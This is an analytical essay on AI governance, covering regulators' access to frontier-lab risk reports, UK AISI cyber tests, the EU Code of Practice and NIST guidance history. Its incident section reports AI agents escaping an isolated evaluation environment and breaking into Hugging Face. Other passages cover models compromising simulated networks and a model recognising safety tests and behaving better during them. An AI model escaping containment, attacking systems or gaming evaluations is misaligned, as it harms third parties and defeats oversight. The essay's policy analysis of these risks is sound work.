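Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much a public version can leave out. It described a significant speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered an overestimate more likely than an underestimate, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were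 low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public statement would have had less reason to ask about the threshold.

Outside readers can also find weak reasoning in the documents a company shares. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

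Anthropic has a reasonable case for not publishing some of this material. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing everything might increase the danger. His argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure to a regulator that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would make disclosure a legal duty instead of leaving it to the company's permission.

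### Testing the models directly

A government that tests a model itself does not have to trust the developer's account of the results, but the developer usually decides which version to provide, when to provide it and whether to switch off the model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began without legal power to demand access, so it has relied on companies' cooperation.

AISI's cyber evaluations in 2026 show how much a capable tester can learn. AISI builds simulated networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. *The Last Ones* is a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to compromise. *Cooling Tower* simulates an industrial control system, and *Zero Energy* is a company network with stronger security and no planted way in.

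| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| By mid-May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
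| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack on The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

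By December, however, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run on the institute's hardest network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A regulator that had advised companies in April to worry mainly about weakly defended networks would have needed to change its advice within eight months.

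In the December test, AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. It is better evidence of what someone could do with a stolen model or one whose safeguards have failed, which a regulator would need to know to advise developers on security. To decide whether a model is safe to release, the regulator would also want results with the safeguards on.

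### What a test score can hide

A success in one of these tests is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all of *n* attempts is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model's true success rate on a task is 5%, it will fail ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, and the tester may report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

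Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so its lead over GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten, is very weak evidence that it is more capable. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded six times, but if the two versions were equally capable, a gain at least that large would still occur nearly one time in five. However, the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which its predecessor had never completed, so the improvement was probably real.

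Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. In its April tests, AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a richer or more patient attacker might have got better results from it than AISI published.

A model may also change after it has been tested. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the better results in May came from a newer version of a month-old model, which had kept the same name. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) warns that organisations may be reassessing threats on the wrong schedule if they do so only when a major new model appears. Guidance that asks for one test before release has the same weakness. It could instead ask developers to repeat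 the test after any substantial further training.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models pass almost all of a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer be used to tell them apart. AISI predicted in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. It built harder networks, but two models now pass the hardest one every time. AISI can tell that these two are more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol on that network, but it needs another test to find out how much more they can do.

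Even estimates of the pace of progress go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. SB 1047's division would have reviewed its guidance every 24 months, in which time the length of the tasks would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

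### Incident reports and the Hugging Face break-in

Accidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The developer usually has the best record of what its model did, while the victim may have little idea where an attack came from. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Cameron's *The five-day gap* presents this delay as a governance problem.

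A strict reporting deadline might not have helped much. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a regulator also needs to know how well developers monitor their own tests.

The agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal evaluation of their cyber abilities. At least one of the models was unreleased. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Küsters for the think tank CEP, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It adds that the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to companies whose models are already on the market.

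The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach a real company, but their accidental escape fits that definition poorly. A developer must also notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission may therefore learn that a model exists without learning that it has broken into another company during a test.

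This gap matters because developers try hardest to bring out dangerous abilities before release, often with the safeguards off. Küsters compared the Act with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggested that the Commission clarify the reporting rules through its Code of Practice, further guidance or a separate mechanism.

American state laws might not have required a report either. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena examined California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or very large damage, which the break-in did not cause.

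The fourth category applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident may meet the condition about tests. It is less clear that the agents deceived anyone, and hardest to show that an incident with limited losses revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need the details of an incident to decide such questions, but under these laws someone has to decide them before the details are due.

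Even a compulsory report could omit most of what a regulator needs. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. An official writing guidance on isolating models during tests would need to know how strong the isolation was, how long the company took to notice that a model had escaped, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have investigative powers and companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed.

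Wider reporting duties could backfire if they discouraged companies from looking for problems. A developer that had to report only what its risk assessments uncovered could avoid reports by doing weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this incentive by setting minimum standards for the assessments, and would keep the burden of reporting low by letting companies report less urgent incidents periodically and in anonymous form. They also criticise some state laws for limiting what agencies can share about companies' internal use of models. Because of these limits, a federal regulator might write its guidance without evidence that a state had already collected.

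### Comparing companies and the EU's first requests

Suppose five developers use the same monitoring tool, and each finds that it missed one serious incident during the year. Each might blame bad luck. A regulator that had all five reports could see that the tool was unreliable and warn everybody. No single developer can make that comparison, because its competitors keep their results confidential and antitrust law makes companies careful about what they exchange.

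Testing models on the same tasks makes some comparisons between them possible. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same expert tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the other two around 50%. With fewer than 100 tasks, the gap between the top two is too small to mean much, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that both companies had reached a similar level and needed similar advice.

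AISI has also estimated that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber abilities. That gives officials a rough idea of how long they have before a new ability appears in models whose safeguards users can remove.

A regulator that wants to learn about companies' documents and internal practices has to ask every company the same questions and be able to require answers. The EU relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily until August 2026. Sharecast News (2026) reported that in May OpenAI was offering the European Commission access to a new cyber model, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage.

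The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests followed the hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

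One group of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The duties include evaluating models, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting models against theft. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

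Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that the requests contained no findings that a company had broken the law. No resulting findings or fines were public by early December, so it is too early to say whether the companies' answers have improved the office's advice.

Companies have less freedom to refuse the EU than METR's subjects have to refuse METR. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine. But a company still chooses what to emphasise in its answer, and the office may not know enough to notice an omission, even if it receives as many documents as Boeing gave the FAA.

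The office can check companies' answers by testing their models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its power to order independent evaluations, which can include access to source code. Detailed rules on model access and the choice of outside experts came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The office did not use this power in its August requests, and the European Commission says the office prefers to begin with technical discussions with companies. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal what a company's official answer leaves out.

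The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in August, so it cannot closely examine every answer from more than 30 companies. It could start by testing the models of the companies whose answers differ most from their competitors'.

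## How guidance is written and revised

After a regulator gathers evidence, its staff must turn it into advice that developers can follow and decide how much to leave to each developer's judgement. They will make mistakes, so they need a way to find and correct them before poor advice becomes standard practice.

### Principles, procedures and rules

A principle gives developers an aim, such as keeping risk acceptable, and lets them choose how to achieve it. A procedure sets out steps, such as testing a model before release and recording the result, but leaves the content of the test open. A detailed rule specifies the test itself. Here is one precaution, against models that can break into company networks, in all three forms:

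| Form | Possible wording | If the drafter is wrong | If the technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Do not release a model that creates an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. | The aim covers only release, and developers may also set "acceptable" too high. | The wording stays valid, but developers may keep using old tests. |
| Procedure | Before release, test whether the model can break into company networks, and record the method and result. | A model may do harm inside the company before the test is due. | A developer may improve a released model without testing it again. |
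| Rule | Run the model ten times against a named simulated network, with 100 million tokens per run. If it ever succeeds, sell it only to approved customers. | The token limit may be too low, so a dangerous model passes. | Every new model succeeds, so the test no longer identifies the most dangerous ones. |

A bad rule is easier to notice than a developer's misinterpretation of a principle, because anyone can read the rule and point out the fault, while the misinterpretation may stay in the developer's private files for years.

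A bad rule misleads every developer at once. Suppose the regulator and each of five developers have a 30% chance of choosing a bad test. On average, 1.5 developers will use a bad test, whether they all follow one rule or each choose for themselves. But if they all follow the same bad rule, they all get the same reassuring result. If they choose for themselves, a developer with a good test may discover a danger that the others missed, and the regulator can warn them.

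*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles. Rules give companies more certainty and usually cost less to enforce. Principles need fewer updates and encourage companies to invent better precautions, but a regulator has to judge each case separately. Companies can also game a rule. The paper cites Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. A frontier model could similarly recognise a safety test and behave more safely during it, even without instruction from its developer.

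### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin with principles and add rules as knowledge grows. A law might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and regulators would watch closely how they did it. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct poor practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would check companies' claims, and governments would urgently hire more experts.

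The paper assesses each requirement separately. It concludes that regulators could already write a rule listing the information developers must report, but that most other requirements should stay fairly abstract for now, in voluntary standards as well as in law. By that reasoning, much of the detail California's legislators wanted from the Frontier Model Division should have waited.

American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements for power plants towards principles. They began this shift in the 1990s because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. As Schuett and colleagues note, the comparison with AI is imperfect. The US military developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did.

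The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and most of them still hold reasonably well:

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. | Mostly true, though testers can measure cyber abilities much better than loss of control. |
| Many safety practices are new. | True of evaluations, less true of protecting model files from theft. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. | Mostly true, though outside testers have built some of the hardest evaluations. |
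| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | True. |
| Regulators lack expertise and information. | Still true of expertise, but the EU can now demand information. |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules. | Probably true, but they may do neither well. |
| Developers can cope with uncertain requirements. | True of the largest, doubtful for smaller ones. |

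The proposal depends most on regulators' ability to judge what companies do. Checking a safety case is usually easier than inventing the precautions in it, and the authors expected regulators to have some of the necessary expertise soon. But the EU's evaluation unit was small when enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argued that companies still partly define safety by their own criteria. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no law requires them to disclose these as choices. The paper proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

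Without competent oversight, a principle amounts to self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed approach might be better if their assumptions fail. But an office that cannot judge a safety case would probably write poor rules too. Requiring a procedure seems safest for such an office, since its staff can at least check that a developer ran a test and published the method. Outside experts can then judge whether the test was any good.

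### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU has probably produced the most detailed official safety guidance for frontier developers. The AI Act sets broad duties for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

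The European Commission's AI Office opened the process to participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Thirteen experts wrote the whole Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Nine of them led the work on the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal to start with principles. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, two others had helped start the UK's AI institute, and leading AI companies signed the Code.

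Outside experts gave the Commission knowledge it would have struggled to hire people for, but only for nine months. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. An office in that position may not notice when its guidance goes out of date.

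The drafters published drafts of the Code of Practice in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025) before the final text of 10 July 2025. Participants could comment in meetings or within two weeks in writing, which is little time to test a proposed safety measure. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters concentrated on clarifications, missing detail and proportionality because they had little time after receiving comments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refined the commitments again but kept the same objectives.

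The text became shorter and narrower by the end. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final chapter has ten. The first draft treated six kinds of danger as systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final chapter has a compulsory list of four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
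- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The chapter still lists automated research as an ability that may contribute to other risks. The subject became more pressing within 16 months. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the AI Office gave an advisory body an overview of recent developments in AI, including the automation of AI research. Shortening the list of compulsory risks to four did not exclude the subject, because developers must still look for other risks.

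### What the Code requires

The chapter combines all three forms of guidance. Its central principle is that a developer may proceed with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them in its safety framework, and must include a safety margin for errors such as weak tests.

The main procedure takes place before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one with the help of evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search. The developer then sends the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to go ahead.

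Some parts are close to detailed rules. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine them. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Stored model files must have at least 256-bit encryption. Detail makes sense here because computer security experts have long experience with encryption, and a reporting deadline does not depend on how models work.

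Samwald and colleagues also wrote some requirements that become stricter without an amendment. Developers must use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond "best practice". If researchers invent a better test next year, developers should start using it or something as good. However, companies and officials may disagree about where the forefront is. Best practice is whatever the developers of these models accept as best, so the industry can keep that baseline low by agreeing on something weak.

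A developer may also replace a listed security measure if its alternative achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. The drafters wrote that a more efficient method with equal or better results should be considered for wider adoption. The office can therefore learn from companies that disagree with it, provided its staff can tell a real improvement from a cheaper, less effective substitute.

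### How the Code changes

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it may propose a simpler process for updates. It may also issue guidance to clarify particular concepts in the meantime. The drafters wanted regular reviews so that companies could plan for them, and would allow emergency changes with immediate effect only in very rare cases.

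Developers have to revise their own documents more often than every two years, which is a long time in frontier AI. A developer must reassess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if an incident, a near miss or a new ability gives it reason to think the framework is inadequate. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The document revised least often therefore contains the general requirements, and companies can change the technical details without waiting for the EU. This arrangement follows the 2024 proposal fairly closely and has the same weakness, which is that staff at the AI Office have to read all the revisions.

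Companies can raise problems with the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, signatories and officials discussed how to implement specific safety measures (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). Regular meetings should quickly reveal requirements that are ambiguous or unworkable, but are less likely to reveal those that are too weak, because signatories have little reason to complain about them.

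### A clause that needed a second document

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a developer has to assign four jobs:

- overseeing risk management, for example through a committee of the board;
- managing the risks, which suits executives such as the head of research;
- supporting and monitoring that work, for example as chief risk officer;
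- giving the board assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate, for example as head of internal audit.

The measure describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient, but a developer can choose another. One condition is that the executive who monitors the risks does not also run activities that may create them, such as research.

This is fairly detailed, but it still leaves hard cases. Suppose a company's chief risk officer also leads a team that trains models to be less deceptive. That work is research, and it might make the models more capable, so a literal reading of the guidance would count against the arrangement. But if the guidance is meant to protect the monitor from commercial pressure to release models, the arrangement might be acceptable.

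On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needed clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the measure's words, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

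The clarification came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. Developers that had already assigned the jobs may now have to reorganise. A checklist makes the measure easier to follow and to enforce, but a company could complete it and still ignore its risk officer. The Code calls for a "healthy risk culture" to prevent this, but that is much harder for an official to check.

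### NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse

American officials began similar work earlier and appear not to have finished it. In July 2024, the AI Safety Institute at NIST published a first draft of AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models to cause serious harm. The draft listed seven objectives, with recommended practices for each. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, welcomed the institute's openness about the difficulty of predicting a model's performance and the early state of methods for evaluating safeguards.

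Reviewers found gaps that the drafters could fix. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after a model's release and for advice on networks of AI systems in which misuse could spread. In its comments, the think tank IAPS recommended ordering the objectives by stage of a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

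The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. According to NIST, the draft drew on comments from more than 70 experts and had a new appendix on how to evaluate models. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research organisations, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. That could mean the group gave good advice or had a lot of influence. Readers can tell which only if an agency explains why it accepted some comments and rejected others.

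Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's page *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* then listed NIST as processing them, and a March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still described the document as a draft. The second draft appeared days before the Biden administration left office, so political changes and turnover at the institute since then probably explain much of the delay.

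NIST's draft can still help, because developers are free to use it. But its advice on evaluations predates the models of 2026, and a company that doubts a recommendation cannot tell whether NIST still supports it. The EU avoided this problem partly because the AI Act required a code and set a deadline for it.

### Fourteen years of bad advice on passwords

NIST's advice on passwords lasted too long for a different reason. In 2003, Bill Burr, a NIST manager, was writing a guideline on how federal agencies should verify people's identities online. NIST published it in 2004 as Special Publication 800-63. Its appendix on password strength helped spread rules requiring a mix of capital letters, numbers and symbols. The guideline also became associated with requiring a new password about every 90 days.

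Burr needed to estimate how many guesses an attacker would have to make. He measured this in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses. He counted four bits for the first character of a password and two for each of the next seven, so a password of eight characters had:

4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits

If an organisation required capital letters and non-letter characters, he added six bits, which means 64 times as many guesses.

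These figures did not come from real passwords. Burr asked NIST's computer administrators to let him examine the ones on their network, but they refused. Under pressure to publish, he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s and adapted estimates of how predictable ordinary English text is.

He lacked evidence about how people respond to the rules. Someone who likes the password "sunshine" will often change it to "Sunshine1". Attackers know this and try the obvious variations first, so the rule adds almost nothing to the number of guesses they need for that person's password. Forced changes have a similar effect, because the next password is often "Sunshine2". Some evidence of this kind already existed in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, where Anne Adams and Angela Sasse reported in 1999 that employees coped with demanding password rules by writing passwords down or choosing weak ones.

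Much better evidence came from a theft in December 2009, when a hacker stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks. The passwords soon became public. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues used these and other leaked passwords to test NIST's method, and found that it was not a valid measure of security. Also in 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given one of a user's earlier passwords, they could guess a later one within about five attempts for 17% of the accounts.

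NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and 2013 but kept the estimates. In June 2017 it reversed the advice, telling organisations not to require mixtures of characters or routine changes. Instead, it told them to check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones, and to require a change if there was evidence that a password had been stolen. Burr, who had retired, told *The Wall Street Journal* that August, "Much of what I did I now regret." In 2025, NIST went from recommending against the old policies to prohibiting them for organisations that follow the guideline.

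The reversal came 14 years after Burr wrote the guidance and seven years after the strongest evidence against it appeared. Organisations had little chance of discovering the error themselves, because a company that suffered no break-in could not tell whether its password policy was the reason. Employees bore most of the inconvenience, while a security manager who relaxed the policy risked being blamed for the next attack.

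Other bodies had also built the advice into their own rules. The payment card industry's security standard required new passwords every 90 days, and auditors checked that companies complied. Its 2022 version added an alternative, but still let companies comply by changing passwords every 90 days when a password was the only protection. Lock-in can therefore outlast the original guidance, because NIST could not correct other bodies' rules.

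The error also persisted despite Burr's caution. His appendix acknowledged that NIST had little data on the passwords people chose and wanted more, but organisations copied the policy without this warning.

The EU's Code lists "strong password enforcement" among its security measures without defining "strong", so a developer might follow either NIST's current advice or the advice NIST abandoned. But the Code's rule on alternatives would let a developer explain why it had dropped the old policy.

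### Making errors easier to correct

Suppose that NIST had written the advice like this in 2004:

> Require passwords to mix letters, numbers and symbols. We expect this to make them about 64 times harder to guess. Our evidence is weak, because we have not tested the estimate on real passwords. We will review this advice in 2006, or as soon as researchers obtain a large set of passwords. You may use a different policy if you can show that it works at least as well. Send us any evidence against this advice, and we will publish a reply within 90 days.

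This version gives a reason researchers can test. If NIST had only called mixed passwords "good practice", nobody could have shown that the estimate of 64 was wrong. The Code explains its general aims in its introduction, but it rarely explains individual figures, such as why 20 business days should be enough for most evaluations. A sentence explaining each figure would help companies and researchers notice when the reason no longer applies.

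When a statement that the evidence is weak appears next to the recommendation, people are more likely to copy both. Medical guideline panels use a formal system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence from high to very low. An AI regulator might give a high rating to the evidence for encrypting model files and a very low one to the evidence for a particular pass mark on a bioweapons test. Developers would then know which advice to question first. Neither the Code nor Burr's guideline graded its recommendations this way.

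Guidance needs a review date because agencies have other work and few people enjoy reopening an old argument. But a date alone would not have been enough for NIST, which revised its guideline twice without correcting the mistake. Guidance also needs a trigger for review, such as the release of new data, which would have meant NIST had to reconsider in 2010. For AI guidance, the trigger might be a model that passes an official test and then causes an incident, or a test that every new model fails.

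When a regulator lets organisations use alternatives to its guidance, their results provide some of the evidence for revising it. If every organisation has to follow the same policy, nobody can compare it with anything else. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that requiring 16 characters, with no other conditions, produced passwords that were harder to guess than short, complex ones and easier to use. NIST changed its advice six years later, and a company free to adopt the longer passwords at once would have been safer in the meantime. The risk with AI is that a developer will describe a cheaper precaution as equivalent, so the regulator should publish its reasons whenever it accepts an alternative.

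People outside the industry also need a way to object to guidance. Developers will usually report advice that is too expensive, while independent researchers have more reason to report advice that is too weak. Publishing replies to objections makes it harder for an agency to ignore either group, or to give in to a company without explaining why.

All this takes staff time, and frequent changes burden developers, who may delay an expensive precaution if they expect the advice to change. An agency with few experts could start with the recommendations that have weak evidence and serious consequences. It could also keep a list of the laws, contracts and standards that refer to its guidance, so that it can warn the people responsible for them when the guidance changes. The value of being able to revise guidance depends on how often the first version is wrong and how much harm it does before the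 agency corrects it.

Password researchers could learn from millions of stolen passwords, but the equivalent evidence about biological weapons would come from attacks. An AI regulator therefore has to look for failures in its guidance before they cause harm. It could pay independent teams to find models that pass its official tests but still have the capabilities those tests are supposed to detect, and treat each one as a reason to revise the guidance.

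## How developers respond to guidance and whether harm falls

A regulator's guidance reduces risk only if it changes what developers do and that change makes a catastrophe less likely. Defenders of SB 1047 largely assumed that developers would follow the guidance without dropping any useful precautions.

It is a lot to assume that developers will take official advice seriously enough to act on it, yet still feel free to do more or choose something better. Organisations do not always manage both. Many kept NIST's password rules for years after researchers had found a better policy.

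### When guidance displaces other precautions

Suppose a developer has 20 people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and 50 working days before release. Its own plan uses all 1,000 person-days. The regulator then recommends a test that takes 300 person-days. The developer can hire more testers, delay the release or drop 300 person-days of its own work. If it drops its own work, the guidance lowers risk only if the recommended test is more useful than the tests it replaced.

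A company that drops some of its own tests to follow mediocre guidance may not know which ones are least useful. If it did, it could drop those first, and the guidance might do little harm. The easiest work to cut is an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has listed, because no official would notice that it had stopped. But companies do little of this work anyway. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to identify unknown risks.

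This kind of displacement happens only when people or time are short. The largest developers have the money to hire experienced testers but can't do it quickly, so the risk is probably greatest in the first months after new guidance appears. A regulator can reduce it by giving plenty of notice and ranking its recommendations by importance.

A safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that follow specified guidance, can also lead some developers to do less. Suppose two developers would test each model for eight weeks because they fear lawsuits, and three others would test for only three weeks. The regulator recommends five weeks, and the legislature protects everyone who complies. The two careful developers lose their legal reason for the last three weeks of testing, while the other three gain a reason to add two weeks. If all five then test for five weeks, the total stays at 25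 weeks. The effect on public safety depends on whether testers find more problems in weeks four and five than in weeks six to eight.

A safe harbour makes a company less careful only if the official minimum is below what the company would otherwise have done, the safe harbour protects it almost completely from liability, and the company was careful mainly to avoid liability. A developer that tests for eight weeks because its staff fear a catastrophe would keep doing so even if the official minimum were shorter. Legislators can also deny protection to a company that knew about a danger the guidance did not cover.

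Common guidance can also cause every developer to make the same mistake. If five developers choose tests independently, and each has a 30% chance of choosing a bad one, the chance that all five choose badly is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If they all rely on one official test that is just as likely to be bad, the chance rises to 30%.

The real difference is smaller, because developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are already similar. The difference also matters only if several companies' models share the danger and the company that finds it warns the others. Developers lose nothing if they run the official test alongside their own. Shared mistakes are most likely when a shortage of testers or a generous safe harbour has led companies to abandon their own methods.

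### Why companies follow advice that does not bind them

The most detailed evidence on how companies treat voluntary guidance comes from American agencies outside AI. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) draws on interviews in 2016 and 2017 with 135 people, about half from industry and a quarter from government agencies. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, focusing most on environmental protection and on food and drugs.

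Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names and then asking some of the people they named for more. This is a good way to study a process that few researchers have examined. But the sample was not random, and he did not measure compliance rates, so his study is better evidence of why companies comply than of how often they do.

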